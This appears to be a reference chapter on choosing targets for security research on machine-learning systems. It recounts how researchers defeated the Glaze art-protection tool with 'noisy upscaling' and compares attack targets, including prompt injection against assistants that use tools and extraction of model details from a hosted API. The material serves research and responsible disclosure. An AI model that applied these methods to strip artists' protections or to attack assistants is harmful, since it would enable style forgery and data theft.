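Glaze is a program that artists use to make their style harder to imitate. To copy a style, a forger further trains an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. The generator can then draw new subjects in that style. Some artists fear that they will lose customers because of this.

Before publishing a picture, an artist can use Glaze to make small changes to it. The changes target the generator's encoder, which turns a picture into a compact list of numbers. They make the encoder represent the picture as if it were in a different style, so a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Here the artist is the defender and uses an adversarial example for protection, and a forger has to remove its effect.

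Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago developed Glaze. According to *Glaze* (2023), artists had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times by June 2023. The group acknowledged that a forger could use pictures from before Glaze existed, and that a future attack might defeat the protection. The group says it repeatedly told artists that Glaze was "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry".

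Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), including Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Before they tried to get around the tools, they found that Glaze protected pictures much less well when they trained the generator with a common public program instead of the one Zhao's group had used, and an artist can't control which program a forger uses.

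The researchers then tried four ways to remove the protection. One simply adds random noise to the pictures, and another uses a second image generator to clean them up. A third is more complicated and needs access to the generator's internals, but it had no significant advantage.

The most effective method was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then runs a program that enlarges and sharpens it. Zhao's group had tested a similar method, with JPEG compression in place of the noise, and found that Glaze resisted it. Hönig and colleagues found that the program magnified the flaws that compression caused. But its developers had trained it on noisy pictures, so it removed noise well, and much of Glaze's protection disappeared along with the noise.

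To measure success, the team chose five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, it trained one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on the same pictures without protection, then used both to generate pictures of ten subjects, such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse. Five people compared each pair of results, judging style and quality separately. The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the picture from the generator trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection makes no difference, and 0% means it always makes the imitation worse.

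Without any attempt to remove Glaze, imitations made from protected pictures were already better than those made from unprotected ones in 30% of pairs. The original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, because imitations succeeded 6% of the time with protected pictures and failed 4% of the time with unprotected ones. With noisy upscaling, the median rate was about 40% or more for each of the three tools.

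A rate of 40% means the tools still had some effect. If the forger could choose the best of the four methods for each picture, the results were at least as good as the unprotected ones for most artists. This comparison favours the forger, because the unprotected generator had only one try. The judges were also not artists. Most of the artists the team contacted didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people's opinions matter too, since they may buy the pictures.

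The protection varied greatly between artists, who had no way to check with the tools how well it worked for them. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had criticised an earlier attack partly because it worked poorly on artists whose styles the generator hadn't already learned. But noisy upscaling didn't depend on an artist's fame, with a success rate of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

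Carlini says the team didn't wait for a repair because an artist can't update a picture after someone has downloaded it. A forger can collect protected pictures now, wait until someone publishes an attack, and then train on them. If, hypothetically, 500 artists a day were using the tool, the usual 90 days of secrecy would expose another 45,000 artists. Before publication, the team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for mistakes and informed the makers of all three tools.

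Zhao's group didn't dispute that the attack worked. They write on the Glaze website that the attack "showed significant results" against all three tools, and that they used what they had learned to improve version 2.1. In another statement there, they describe protecting art as "an ongoing battle" and expect artists to treat their pictures again when a better version appears. They write of their own efforts, "Will it be perfect? Probably not." They also say that the researchers behind the attack "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience and the steps they are willing to take".

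The two groups mainly disagree about whether temporary protection is worth having. Treating a picture again helps against a forger who hasn't saved the old copy, and version 2.1 helps with new pictures. Many artists have to show their work online to find customers, so they may prefer weak protection to none. But Hönig and colleagues fear that a false sense of security leads artists to publish work they would otherwise keep private. The forger also needs little extra effort, since every step of noisy upscaling used existing software.

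Carlini has the better argument about pictures that are already online. But Glaze could be patched for future pictures, as version 2.1 shows. A short, fixed notice period could have let artists read about the attack and install the new version on the same day. The benefit would depend on how long the new version resists attack, and Hönig and colleagues expect that forgers will be able to adapt to it.

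### Comparing six targets

The table below is this reference's own application of the criteria. The ratings are judgements and would change with the particular product.

| Target | Who would attack it, and at what cost? | What can an outsider test? | Where might new ideas come from? | Can the owner fix a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual ad blocker | Publishers and ad networks; one pattern can serve many pages | Almost everything, because it runs in the browser | Attackers who control only part of the input | Each pattern, but not the general weakness |
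| Malware detector | Criminals; known tricks are often enough | A copy sold to home users, but little of a company's private system | Programs that must still run after the change | Often quickly for known files, slowly for a bad design |
| Phishing detector | Phishers; blurring a logo costs almost nothing | Very little without the owner's help | Measuring which simple tricks work, and why | Usually |
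| Traffic-sign recogniser | Saboteurs, who could also remove the sign | A car she owns or rents, on private land | A system that remembers signs and sees them from many angles | Slowly, if cars need a visit to a garage |
| Hosted language model | Competitors, and people looking for private text | Paid queries | Features that only the commercial service offers | The interface, but not easily what the model has memorised |
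| Assistant with tools | Thieves and spies; one email may be enough | Her own accounts, with invented data | How separate parts of the product pass data to each other | Each route, but not the confusion of data with instructions |

A phishing detector faces many real attackers, which makes it an excellent target for a researcher who works with its owner. Other researchers would struggle to find out what the detector did, so it is a poor target for them. Traffic-sign recognition is easier for an outsider to study, because a researcher can rent a car and test it thoroughly, as earlier studies did. Few attackers would profit from fooling the car, but the research is still worth doing, mainly because a failure could kill someone and because cars also misread signs without an attacker.

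Assistants with tools do well on most of the criteria. An attack can take few resources, the damage can be serious, and a researcher can test the product on herself. But finding a prompt injection in yet another product may not teach anyone anything new. A researcher who chooses these assistants would do better to look for a reason why a whole group of products fails.

### New or important?

An important problem can offer little that is scientifically new. Phishers who blur a logo to evade detection do more harm than attackers who compute gradients, but a paper reporting that blurring works would struggle to count as novel. The most common attacks get the least attention if researchers avoid such problems, but researchers who study nothing else may repeat what companies' own analysts already know.

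Conferences push researchers towards novelty, but a new vulnerability may not be enough to get a paper accepted. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a programme committee member of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes the 20 submissions its author reviewed, of which only two were accepted. Many of the rejected papers reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and some of the technical work was impressive. In the reviewer's view, most failed because they read like technical reports. They described a target, an attack and a result, but didn't ask a clear research question, define the attacker carefully or justify their choice of targets.

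This is one person's account, and two acceptances out of 20 is close to the 2.5 expected from the conference's acceptance rate that year (253 of 1,995 submissions, or 12.7%). But the advice is still relevant to choosing a target. A researcher who tests a product only because she found a bug in it will have trouble explaining what the bug shows about other products. The reviewer also noticed that a striking majority of the papers had used AI, especially language models, to find vulnerabilities. As this gets easier, a single new bug will probably impress reviewers even less.

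One of the accepted papers also read somewhat like a technical report. The committee took it because the vulnerabilities it described were so serious. Importance can therefore make up for a lack of scientific novelty, though *Reviewing at S&P 2026* warns authors not to count on it.

In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) advises researchers to aim for important discoveries rather than papers that are just good enough to publish. He suggests imagining that every experiment succeeds and writing the conclusion before doing the work. If the conclusion contains nothing beyond the results, he drops the project. For a deployed system, a conclusion such as "this assistant leaked an email" would probably fail this test. Other developers could use a conclusion such as "link filters don't protect assistants that can reach a site that fetches other pages."

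Carlini also suggests doing work that nobody else would do soon. He measures a contribution by how many months later someone else would have published the same thing. By this measure, extracting the width of OpenAI's models was a small contribution, because another person published the attack only a week later. But Carlini's team had warned the companies months earlier. The measure works well for scientific priority, but it doesn't count the practical value of a careful person finding a flaw first.

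Importance also changes with time. Carlini thinks he is better at breaking defences for image classifiers than he was ten years ago, but that the world no longer needs more papers of that kind. A researcher can also work on a topic too early. Reviewers at security conferences rejected his paper on poisoning unlabelled training data several times because they didn't believe that training on such data worked. It later won an award. A researcher who strictly followed the cost-driven method might never have started the project, since there was hardly anything to attack at the time.

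### One bug or a class of bugs

In the early 2010s, Carlini found about a hundred vulnerabilities in websites. He reported them to the developers and usually published nothing, because nobody would learn anything from the individual bugs. For his first research paper, he and a colleague examined popular Chrome extensions and found that more than half were vulnerable. They told the developers first, but also published the results, because fixing those extensions wouldn't stop other programmers from making the same mistakes.

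It helps to ask whether a finding would still matter after the owner fixed the flaw. The attack on OpenAI's models relied on one interface that combined logit bias with log probabilities, and the company closed that route. But the mathematics behind the attack applies to any service that reveals enough scores. The poisoning of image datasets is an even clearer case, because new datasets kept appearing without protection after the maintainers of older ones had added it.

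Studying a class of bugs usually means testing several products, which requires more time and permission from more companies. It also makes disclosure harder. If five assistants share a flaw and four companies fix it within a month, publishing it protects users of future products but exposes the fifth company's customers. An individual user may benefit more from a report on one serious bug in a product she uses every day than from a general result. A researcher can reasonably report the bug at once and save the paper for the general result, if she finds one.

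### Curiosity and expected harm

In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, Carlini (2024) says he adds ideas to a text file and, when he needs a project, picks whichever seems most interesting, exciting or important. In *Why I attack*, he says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles. He wrote that essay in response to messages by Zhao, who, by Carlini's account, believes Carlini doesn't care about improving security.

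A researcher's motive doesn't determine whether the work is useful. Someone who attacks Glaze for fun gives artists the same information as someone who does it out of concern for them. Carlini argues that people are more productive when their work interests them and is also important. In his 2026 essay, he treats impact as skill multiplied by the importance of the area, so a researcher may contribute more in a less important area that suits her.

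Curiosity is a poor guide to where harm occurs. Researchers who like puzzles are drawn to elegant defences and may leave a tax office's weak identity check to criminals. Curiosity also doesn't limit what a researcher publishes. Before choosing, she can ask who would gain most from a working attack. If criminals could use it immediately and neither the owner nor the users could respond, she has a good reason to choose another target, however interesting the puzzle is. Choosing the most interesting of the remaining targets has little downside and may keep her going through months of failed attempts.

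A researcher should expect some projects to fail. Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and recommends beginning with the part most likely to go wrong. On a deployed system, that is often getting access rather than developing the attack. Before developing an attack, she can spend a day sending ordinary inputs to see whether she gets an answer, whether the same input gets the same answer twice, and how soon the system blocks her.
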